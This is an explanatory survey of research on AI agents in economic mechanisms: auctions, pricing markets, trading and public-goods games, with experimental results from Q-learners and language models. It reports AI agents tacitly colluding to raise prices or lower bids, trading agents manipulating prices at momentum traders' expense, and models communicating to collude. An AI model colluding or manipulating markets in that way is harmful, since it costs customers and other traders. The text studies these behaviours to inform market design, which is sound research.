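The running example is a drug company that designs trials to persuade a regulator. The company wants every drug approved, and the regulator wants to approve only good ones. If both know that a third of drugs are good, the best trial for the company recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator loses nothing by approving it, and two-thirds of all drugs are approved. A perfectly accurate trial would get only a third approved.

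Without a common prior, the company and the regulator both have to learn the odds from earlier drugs. The mechanism forecasts each new drug's chance of being good, and these forecasts are calibrated, so about a third of the drugs given a one-third chance turn out to be good. The company then picks the trial that would work best if the forecast were right and the regulator made small mistakes. For example, recommending only 40% of bad drugs would lower the approval rate to 60%, but a recommended drug would be about 56% likely to be good, so the regulator would have a clear reason to approve it.

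Because the trials depend on how past drugs turned out and not on what the regulator decided, the regulator can't gain by rejecting drugs now to get better trials later, as the buyer did by underreporting. It also sees each trial's design before deciding, so the company can't lure it with good terms and then quietly change them.

Ordinary no-regret conditions are too weak for this mechanism. A regulator with inside information could use it under some trial designs and ignore it under others, and still have no regret. Camara and colleagues therefore require low *counterfactual internal regret*, meaning the agent makes full use of any information that its behaviour under other policies would reveal. If the regulator meets this condition and knows no more than the company, the company's average result approaches that of the best single trial in hindsight. If the regulator has private information,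 some of the shortfall may remain however long they interact. The approach covers only one agent, so it doesn't address how several learners affect one another.

### How much of this applies to language models

Spontaneous coupling requires agents that learn while they play each other. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow for use in live markets, and Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that agents trained beforehand may be less prone to collude. The same agents must also keep meeting. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) tested this by randomising who faced whom, and found that lasting partnerships led to higher prices.

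A language model doesn't normally keep a table of estimates, and it can play badly under a strategy-proof rule even with no past payoffs to mislead it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran one-off second-price auctions with three bidders whose values ranged from 0 to 49. Four older models bid too little on average, by between 0.5 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 5.3 (Gemma 3 27B). Their written plans often applied first-price auction logic, such as bidding just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

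These models needed different help than the Q-learners did. Telling them that a bid decides whether they win, but not what they pay, cut their average error from 3.20 to 1.95. Asking them to think about what their rivals would do raised it from 3.16 to 3.93.

More capable models made almost no errors under the standard description of the rule. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to an average error of 8.7. It often derived the equilibrium for a first-price auction instead, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. GPT-5 was unaffected. The wording resembles the menus that Banchio and Mantegazza recommend sending to simple learners after each round. The experiment didn't test sending menus after each round, but a designer would be wise to test any such message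 on the models in the market before using it.

The model an owner uses can matter as much as the rule. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout made a truthful winning bid in all 30 trials of one mechanism, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. The outcome was efficient in every trial, so a designer who checked only who won would have missed the difference.

A prompt may also change what an agent wants. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG can then fail, because it assumes that each agent has one fixed set of values. The paper shows that some combination of prompts would make lying worthwhile, but not how often ordinary prompts do.

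Language models can also learn from a record of past play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that agents which update their beliefs about one another and learn to respond well will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This does not guarantee that they will play the dominant strategy of a single round, which may be what the designer wants. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium, because each player expects the other to retaliate against a defection. Better reasoning could therefore replace accidental cooperation between bidders or sellers with deliberate cooperation.

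## Collusion among pricing, bidding and trading agents

Algorithmic collusion occurs when algorithms reach prices above the competitive level, or bids below it, without an explicit agreement. The competitive level is the equilibrium sellers or bidders would reach if they met only once. Members of a cartel, by contrast, explicitly agree on what to charge, which competition law usually forbids. High prices alone aren't collusion, since they can also come from scarce goods, rising costs or a lack of rivals.

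Definitions of collusion differ on how the high prices have to arise. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broad definition that covers any uncompetitive outcome learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Many economists also look for evidence that the agents punish price cuts. The Q-learners in the previous section would meet the broad definition but fail this test, because they cooperated through spontaneous coupling and had no memory of their rivals' actions.

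### Sellers that set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues built the standard test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and a Q-learner sets each firm's price after seeing the previous prices. With 100 potential customers, their demand formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
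|---|---|---|
| **Both charge 1.47** | 22 | 22 |
| **Both charge 1.92** | 34 | 34 |
| **First charges 1.66, second 1.92** | 41 | 20 |

The one-period equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. A seller charging 1.92 can gain 7 by undercutting its rival. But if the rival responds by dropping to 1.47 and both stay there for even one period, the undercutter loses 12. A patient seller that expects retaliation therefore keeps its price at 1.92.

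The Q-learners typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They also retaliated against price cuts, with both agents charging less for a while and then gradually returning to high prices. However, they needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, and a competitor could easily have exploited them in the meantime.

Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods. They asked each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was a computer. In each period, the agent saw up to 100 periods of history and the notes it had written to itself. The researchers did 21 runs with each of two versions of the prompt. In one, they repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and in the other, they pointed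 out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the prompt about profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. An owner could easily write either prompt without intending to affect competition.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues looked through the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with either a warning about price wars or advice to undercut. The warning raised the agent's next price by about 0.04, or 5% of the monopoly markup, and the advice lowered it by about the same amount.

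The agents retaliated only mildly. With the prompt about profitability, an agent cut its price by only about 0.01 after its rival cut by 0.10, although the effect lasted several periods. If the same pattern held for large cuts, a seller that moved permanently from 1.92 to 1.66 would earn 39 per period instead of 34, even after its rival eventually cut its own price by about 0.05. Undercutting would therefore have been profitable, unless the agents reacted much more harshly to large cuts than to small ones. The agents' expectation of a price war probably did more to keep prices high than the retaliation they would actually have faced.

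### Sellers that choose quantities

The two firms in the previous section that misinformed their own agents were in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. When both were honest with their agents, each produced 20 units and earned 400. If each had produced 15 units, each would have earned 450.

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had GPT-4 agents choose quantities and decide how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs with two firms, average prices ranged from 110% to just over 180% of the equilibrium price. Some firms produced only half their equilibrium quantity.

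Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the shortfall in production was deliberate. GPT-4 found the equilibrium in all three runs against each of two opponents, one that always played the equilibrium and one that always chose the best reply to the previous period. It also invested close to the best amount. But investing well was easy, because the maximum was almost always best. Both opponents also soon settle down, whereas another language model may keep changing its output, so some of the shortfall could still have been a failure to optimise.

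With five firms of different sizes, prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The smallest firm, with 5% of the market, produced more than its equilibrium quantity and earned over twice its equilibrium profit while the larger firms restricted their output. When Deshpande and Jacobson made the two largest firms always choose the best reply to the previous period, prices fell almost to the equilibrium level. Those firms calculated their replies from the market's true equations, which a designer would rarely know.

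### Auction format and feedback

For bidding agents, a designer can start with the payment rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two Q-learners bidding for an item worth 1 to each of them. Bids could range from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and each of the 1,000 runs lasted a million auctions. In equilibrium, both agents would bid 0.95 whether the winner pays the highest bid (a first-price auction) or the second-highest (a second-price auction). The Q-learners did this in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions they bid 0.24 on average.

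Suppose both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. If one tries higher bids, it learns to stay at 0.35, which is enough to win and costs less than 0.40. The other keeps losing, so it experiments until it also bids 0.35. They now share the wins as before but pay more. Both have learned that 0.30 earns more, so they eventually return to it. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to keep its bid close to its rival's, and bids rise to the top of the range.

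Banchio and Skrzypacz tested whether second-price auctions do better because honesty is a dominant strategy. They had the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids. None of these payment rules gives bidders a dominant strategy, but the agents still competed fully when most of the weight was on the lower bid. Collusion became more common as the weight on the winner's own bid increased.

More sophisticated agents could reverse the ranking. In a second-price auction, two agents can take turns winning, with one bidding 0.95 and the other 0.05. The winner pays 0.05, and the other has almost nothing to gain by outbidding it because it would have to pay 0.95. In a first-price auction, the agent whose turn it is to win has to bid low to keep the price low, so its rival can outbid it cheaply. Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate that, with very small bid increments, taking turns is an equilibrium in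 first-price auctions only if agents value the next auction's profit at least 62% as much as the current one's. In second-price auctions, it is an equilibrium at almost any level of patience.

If the auction has to be first-price, the designer can tell every bidder the lowest bid that would have won, as described in the previous section. With this feedback, Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents bid about 0.90. An agent that had raised its bid from 0.30 to 0.35 could see that 0.30 would have lost, so it had no reason to go back. Google introduced this feedback in 2019, when it switched its display auctions to the first-price format. But agents with a memory could use the feedback to check whether a rival was keeping to its turn.

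Other changes gave mixed results. A third bidder made collusion harder, but the agents colluded again when they put more weight on the future. A minimum bid of 0.20 mostly just removed the lowest bids. Adding outside bids, drawn at random between 0 and 1, had a larger effect. The two agents then usually bid 0.60 or 0.65, although they would have earned most by both bidding 0.50.

### Which seller the platform shows

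A marketplace can make price cuts more rewarding by deciding which sellers its customers see. Suppose the platform in the two-seller example shows only the cheaper product and picks one at random if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 1.80, each earns about 28 per period on average. A seller that undercuts the other by 0.01 doubles its profit. Without the rule, the best price cut raised profit by only about a fifth.

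But the rule also makes retaliation harsher, because a price war now pushes both prices down to cost and leaves the sellers with almost no profit. The platform can protect a seller that cuts its price by continuing to show it unless a rival undercuts it by a wide margin. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, simulated both kinds of rule with Q-learners and found that low prices may require a rule that takes past behaviour into account and treats sellers unequally. Customers also lose some choice when the platform hides products, so prices must fall enough to compensate them.

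### Turnover and a mix of models

Retaliation matters less to an agent that will soon face different competitors. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest that platforms keep introducing new agents, retire weak ones and shuffle the rest between groups. The randomised experiment in the previous section, where lasting partnerships raised prices, supports shuffling. Idowu and colleagues illustrate the effect of newcomers with the French mobile market, where three operators avoided offering low-cost plans until Free Mobile entered in 2012. All three then launched cheap brands.

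This conflicts with limits on entry. The cap of five agents that maximised the owners' gains in the earlier marketplace would also keep the same five agents together. Regularly re-auctioning short licences would allow some turnover without raising the number of agents. But an owner could still replace an agent with a copy, so turnover might not change how the agents behave.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend using models from different developers, and cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which diversity reduced collusion among language models. But *Who Leads and Who Collects*, a 2026 study of markets with more than two sellers, found that mixing models from different vendors doesn't by itself reduce collusion. Some models are more inclined to collude than others, and a single seller's model can determine how high prices are or how stable they remain.

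*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which uses agents built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, predicts that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, meaning how much they value future profits. In the two-seller example, undercutting gains a seller 7 once and then costs it 12 in every later period if the rival retaliates permanently, so it is worthwhile only for an agent that values next period's profit at less than about 40% of this period's. One such agent is enough to bring prices down, however patient its rival is. Adding a different model could make collusion easier if that model is more patient, so a designer should test how each model prices against the others.

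### When some owners do without an AI agent

Some owners may prefer to set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies how this affects a market where AI agents have been keeping prices high. In the model, $N$ sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each chooses a price between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers and earns its price. They model a person setting prices by hand as a no-regret learner.

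The market starts in an *adoption equilibrium*, in which no owner could earn more by replacing its AI agent with a no-regret learner while the other agents kept their strategies. This condition is weaker than Nash equilibrium because it rules out gains from only one kind of switch. It suits the deployment game, where owners choose between the agents available to them.

Suppose every agent charges 1 and threatens to charge 0 forever if anyone undercuts. A learner will soon undercut, and the price will fall to 0. The agents could instead threaten to charge $1/N$, which is enough to deter an owner from switching to a learner. Each seller already earns $1/N$ from its share of the market, and a learner could earn only slightly less by undercutting the new price. If an owner switches anyway, the price falls only to about $1/N$.

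Cleverer threats can keep the price somewhat higher, but there is a limit. Suppose ten sellers share the market equally, so each earns 0.1. In an adoption equilibrium, a learner that replaces one of the agents can't earn more than 0.1 either. If the other sellers' lowest price were above 0.5 more than a fifth of the time, the learner could earn more than 0.1 by always charging 0.5. So their lowest price can be above 0.5 at most 20% of the time, and above any other price $p$ at most a fraction $0.1/p$ of the time. Adding this up over all prices shows that the average market price is at most

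$$\frac{1 + \ln N}{N}.$$

This is 0.06 for a hundred sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.85 for two, so one switch may achieve little in the two-seller markets that most experiments use.

Collina and colleagues prove a limit of the same order whenever the owner that switches to a learner was earning no more than the median. The limit can fail when the most profitable seller switches. If one agent takes the whole market by charging just under 1, while the others stay at 1 because they threaten one another, a learner that replaced that agent would also charge just under 1. If $M$ owners switch, the price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$, whichever owners they are and whatever the remaining agents do. This limit is 0.41 for three learners and 0.09 for five.

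Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether less profitable sellers behave like no-regret learners, not just the most profitable ones. Deshpande and Jacobson's results support controlling the largest firms. The difference comes from the markets they study. When customers all go to the cheapest seller, even a small seller can bring the price down, but in a Cournot market a small firm can't produce enough to do so.

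All the limits on the price after a single switch assume that the other AI agents keep their old strategies. If they know who has switched and choose new strategies in response, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. The threats in the old strategies held down the earnings of an agent that switched, but the new strategies can let the learner earn a lot while prices remain high. This may become the more realistic case as agents get better at recognising their opponents.

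### Speculators with private information

Collusion between trading agents harms other traders. Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth 10 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each buys 3.33 units and gains 11.1, but if they collude and buy only 2.5 units each, each gains 12.5. Under collusion the price rises by 5 instead of 6.7, so it reflects less of what the speculators know, and anyone who sells to them gets a worse price.

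Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning speculators can learn to hold back in this way without communicating. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the reason depends on how much random trading there is. When there is little random trading, the agents learn that trading too aggressively will push the price past a threshold and provoke the others into trading aggressively too. When there is a lot, an agent may try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck and avoid such trades from then on, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, the agents didn't collude.

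Whatever its cause, the collusion makes prices less informative and makes it harder for other investors to trade without moving them. A regulator that looks only for retaliation would miss collusion that comes from bad luck.

In follow-up work, the same researchers gave the speculator agents the ability to plan, and they learned to manipulate prices at the expense of momentum traders, who buy when prices rise. After good news, the speculators bought so much that the price rose above the asset's true value. Momentum traders then bought too, and the speculators sold to them before the price came back down.

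*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why speculators should find it difficult to coordinate without an agreement. Once a bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that departed from the plan. The AI agents nevertheless learned to coordinate through strategies triggered by price movements, and they made prices much less stable when momentum trading was strong.

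### The dispute over real markets

Nearly all of these results come from simulations, and some depend on how the simulation is set up. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding but showed that the collusion can disappear when the Q-learners have different settings. They found no collusion when Q-learners faced other popular learning algorithms. They argue that collusion this fragile in a simulation where nothing else changes is unlikely to arise in a real market, where conditions keep changing.

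Bichler and colleagues offer another explanation for why some advertising exchanges lost revenue after switching to first-price auctions. Firms that bid for advertisers often try to maximise return on investment instead of profit. If an advert is worth 10, cutting the price paid from 8 to 5 multiplies profit by 2.5 but return on investment by 4. These bidders therefore have a stronger reason to bid low when they pay their own bid. Bichler and colleagues found that with little competition, such bidders bring in less revenue under first-price rules even in equilibrium, so a fall in revenue wouldn't prove collusion.

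Fish and colleagues use language models instead of Q-learners, to answer an older objection that Q-learners are impractical for real firms. The models' prices stayed high when the researchers added random changes in demand, made the firms unequal, mixed different pricing agents or used the newer GPT-5.2. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the tests covered a simple market over a fixed period.

Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because trading algorithms, unlike people, would not behave differently in a laboratory than in real life. This answers only part of the objection. An algorithm may follow the same rules in both places, but a real market has other traders and events that the simulation leaves out, and Bichler and colleagues' results show how much an algorithm's opponents can matter.

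Evidence from real prices is more limited. Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only where they had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted. The researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from changes in pricing patterns. Even so, the result is hard to explain by better demand forecasts, because these should also have helped stations without competitors and those whose rivals hadn't adopted.

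Simulations may also understate collusion by preventing agents from talking. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, agents could communicate only through prices. The researchers cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, in which language models could communicate in other ways and did so to collude.

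## Free-riding and mechanisms for public goods

Sellers that avoid undercutting one another harm their customers, but in other settings a designer wants agents to hold back. Agents that share a server all do better if each limits its use, and agents that share a list of fraudulent sellers all do better if each pays its share. Each owner does better still if its own agent benefits from the others' restraint or payments without doing the same, which economists call free-riding.

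### A three-player example

Suppose three owners each have 1 unit, which they can keep or give to a shared project. The project multiplies each unit by 1.5 and splits the result equally, so every unit given returns 0.5 to each owner, including the giver. One owner's payoff depends on what the other two do:

| | Neither of the others gives | One gives | Both give |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
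| **Withhold** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If all three owners give, each gets 1.5, and if nobody gives, each gets 1. But an owner earns 0.5 more by withholding, whatever the other two do, so withholding is a dominant strategy and each owner ends up with 1.

A fine of more than 0.5 for withholding makes giving the dominant strategy. With a fine of 0.6, withholding earns 0.4, 0.9 or 1.4, which is 0.1 less than giving in each case, so everyone gives and nobody pays the fine.

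If owners have different uses for their units, the fine should equal the harm to the other owners, like the charge at the price-comparison server. Here the fine is 1 per unit withheld, because each unit contributed gives the other two owners 0.5 each.

The designer must be able to see who contributed, collect fines and estimate what each contributed unit returns. If it can't estimate the return, it could instead learn a suitable tax or subsidy from how the agents respond. Without such a designer, the agents have to enforce contributions themselves. This creates a second temptation to free-ride, because punishing a free-rider lowers the punisher's own payoff but benefits the whole group.

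### When agents punish one another

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6 before being shared out. Agents first chose between an institution with sanctions and one without. In the sanctioning institution, members could spend one token to give another member one token as a reward, or to take away three as a punishment. Each agent also received a separate allowance of 20 tokens per round, so it would earn 52 per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

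Some of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the worst free-riders. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, free-rode (contributed five tokens or fewer) 69% of the time, and joined the sanctioning institution only 28% of the time. None of the four conventional models free-rode, and three chose the sanctioning institution at least 97% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. But the conventional models mostly gave rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

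Groups could also contribute a lot and still do badly. With o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, agents contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which would have earned them about 47.5 per round without sanctions. They earned 37 instead, less than if nobody had contributed. Each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total earnings by four, so the agents' punishments probably destroyed more than the shared project created.

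Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar game with groups of four agents, using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Allowing punishment raised final-round contributions from 3 tokens to about 15 in the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in the models.

The models had less room to improve, because their contributions didn't decline over the rounds as people's do. Without punishment, the 7-billion-parameter model still contributed 15.6 of its 20 tokens in the final round. The largest model contributed only 8, but punishment didn't help it either.

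The agents also often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more were punished more. Only agents using the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Revenge doesn't explain this, because being punished in one round barely predicted whether an agent would punish others in the next. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

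Teo considers the finding about the targets of punishment secondary and in need of replication, and all the models were small and old. Still, a designer can't assume that agents with the power to punish will target only those who withhold contributions, as a fine would. If agents can instead report one another to an authority, they may make false reports against rivals.

### How four mechanisms make cooperation rational

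*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four kinds of mechanism that don't rely on agents' goodwill. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). They told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

One of their four games was the three-player game above. The others were:

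- The prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Each seller therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge 2.
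- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides whether to share the returns. The partner always earns more by keeping them, so the investor does better to hold back. Each then gets 4, whereas investing and sharing would have brought each of them 10.

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. The gap that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found between reasoning and conventional models had therefore largely disappeared, although the agents in their study played repeatedly and were not told to maximise their own payoffs.

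The simplest mechanism is repetition with the same players. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so four more followed on average. If everyone gives until somebody withholds, and nobody gives after that, an agent that withholds gains 0.5 immediately but loses 0.5 in every later round. The later losses total 2 on average, so giving is worthwhile.

Under the reputation mechanism, agents meet new players each round but can see how those players behaved before. Free-riders can then expect their future partners to withhold. But an agent that withheld to punish a free-rider looks like a free-rider itself, so Tewolde and colleagues tested a second version that also showed how each player's past partners had behaved.

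Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a third party that announces its plan in advance. In the public goods game, a good plan is to give on everyone's behalf if all three players delegate, and otherwise to withhold for those who delegated. Delegating is then a dominant strategy. If the other two delegate, a player earns 1.5 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If either of the others refuses, the mediator withholds for the player, who would have withheld anyway.

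Finally, owners can sign a contract to pay one another depending on what each does. Suppose the contract lets each owner who gives collect 0.3 from each of the other two. If all three give, the payments cancel out. An owner who withholds saves 0.5 but forgoes 0.6, so giving is dominant. This works like the fine of 0.6, except that the money goes to the other owners and everyone has to accept the contract first.

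Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support cooperation as an equilibrium, though repetition and reputation do so only if future rounds are likely enough. But universal defection, with everyone rejecting any contract, is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine how much the models will cooperate.

### Why contracts and mediation did best

The scale below runs from 0%, the average payoff if everyone defects, to 100%, the average if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models replace less successful ones.

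| Mechanism | Public goods game | All four games | All four games after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, own record only** | 17% | 32% | not tested |
| **Reputation, partners' records too** | 10% | 23% | not tested |
| **Mediation** | 47% | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 88% | 80% | 100% |

When the mechanism is repetition or reputation, each agent has to judge in every round whether the others will cooperate. In the first round of the public goods game with reputation, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode at least half the time. Agents also cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record, so a good reputation brought little benefit. Agents cooperated even less when they were shown the partners' records, perhaps because the models struggled with the longer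 histories.

Contracts and mediation can work with only one good proposal. Every agent proposed a contract or a mediator, the group voted, and only the winning proposal took effect. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts would have made giving a dominant strategy, so once the group accepted one of these, each agent did best by giving, whatever the others did. The models were worse at designing mediators for this game, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning one, which explains much of mediation's lower score.

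Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between repeats, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" to models that occasionally defected.

The simulation of selection started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those with above-average payoffs, as if owners were switching to whichever model earned most. Without a mechanism, this removed the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that failed to cooperate lost share, and payoffs rose almost to the level of full cooperation. Qwen's early advantage under contracts shrank as the population changed.

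Selection helps the designer here because the mechanism has made cooperation profitable. But this result is based on payoffs that the six models had already earned, so it doesn't account for owners who build new agents to exploit the mechanism. Contracts and mediators also need enforcement, which the experiment provided automatically. The 99% for repetition is perhaps more surprising, because repetition doesn't need an enforcer.

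A platform that wants both competition and cooperation faces a conflict. Shuffling agents between groups makes it harder for them to collude on prices, but it also replaces repetition with something closer to the reputation mechanism, under which the models cooperated much less. Contracts that reward contributions to a public good could also let sellers reward one another for charging high prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm everyone else.

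### Describing a rule is different from enforcing it

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling agents about a mechanism gets the same results. It used 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. Without any mechanism, 15 models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time overall, but only 47% in scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma.

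The researchers then added descriptions of five mechanisms to the prompts of six models. The mechanisms were non-binding messages, binding contracts, contracts with penalties, side payments, and a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. All five improved the average result. The mediator raised the share of best outcomes from 62% to about 93%, but contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points.

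Contracts and messages made outcomes worse in one type of game, Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but they crash if neither swerves. When told in the prompt that the other side would swerve, models often went straight. Contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%.

The added text didn't change the payoffs in the scenarios, so some of the improvement probably came from models doing what the text suggested. The mediator's result is the clearest sign of this. A recommendation can help players coordinate when they want to match each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player still does better by defecting. Nearly a third of the scenarios were prisoner's dilemmas, so the models must have cooperated in at least three-quarters of them to reach 93% overall, following advice that gave a self-interested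 player no reason to cooperate. The mediators in CoopEval are different because they act for the players who delegate to them and can withhold cooperation if anyone refuses to delegate.

Models that cooperate under one wording of a scenario may not cooperate under another. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the scenarios, the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and showed only the payoffs, models defected 91% of the time. An owner's instruction to maximise profit could also make an agent less cooperative.

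In CoopEval, the mechanisms did determine how many points each agent earned, although the points had no value outside the experiment. A real fine has the further advantage of affecting the agent's owner, who loses money if the agent ignores the fine and so has a reason to replace the agent. An agent that ignores an instruction in its prompt costs its owner nothing, and may even earn more than one that obeys.

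### AI agents that copy people

A designer could also regulate how AI agents treat the people who share a public good with them, though the effect depends on how many agents there are. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated 1,024 human players in groups of five. AI agents replaced a share $\rho$ of each player's neighbours. Over thousands of generations, strategies that earned more became more common.

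Requiring the AI agents to always give didn't make people more willing to give. In the three-player game, for example, a person still gains 0.5 by withholding, however many others give. When people could set the behaviour of the AI agents around them, they made the agents give but kept withholding their own contributions. People gave more readily only when the agents had to copy them.

The three-player game shows why. Suppose each of your two co-players is a copying agent with probability $\rho$. Giving costs you 1 and returns 0.5 from your own unit. It also makes an average of $2\rho$ co-players give, and each of their units returns another 0.5 to you. Your net gain from giving is therefore

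$$-1 + 0.5 + 0.5 \times 2\rho = \rho - 0.5,$$

so giving pays if more than half of your co-players are copying agents. For a group with $k$ co-players and a multiplier of $r$, Hintze and Adami found that giving is worthwhile when

$$r \geq \frac{k+1}{\rho k + 1}.$$

With a multiplier of 1.5, the required share of copying agents rises from half in a group of three towards two-thirds in very large groups.

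The simulation counts the payoff of the person being copied but not that of the agent's owner. An owner whose agent gives would earn 0.5 less than one whose agent withholds, so in a deployment game, owners would avoid copying agents unless the law required them. Hintze and Adami also assume that agents copy perfectly within the same round, which would require them to know what a person was about to do. The rule has no effect in a market where AI agents deal only with one another, because there is no person to copy.

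### One agent each or one agent for all

A single agent acting for all three owners in the public goods game would give all three units, because it would count the benefit to everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how much this arrangement helps in 77 more realistic scenarios by comparing a coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The scenarios involved sharing a budget for AI computing, merging code before a release, scheduling urgent appointments at a full clinic, and arranging group orders or bookings.

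With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value in the computing scenarios, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could message one another and 7% for teams whose agents couldn't communicate. The gap was smaller in code merging, where the coordinator achieved 92% and the team 81%. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

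As computing teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A fine for inactivity would add little incentive to act, even though this looks like free-riding, because an idle agent also left its own user's jobs undone. No one on the teams seems to have taken responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

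Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when their leader was instructed to rank jobs by value. For code merging, telling the Opus agents the order of priority worked about as well without a leader. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking patients raised the Opus teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

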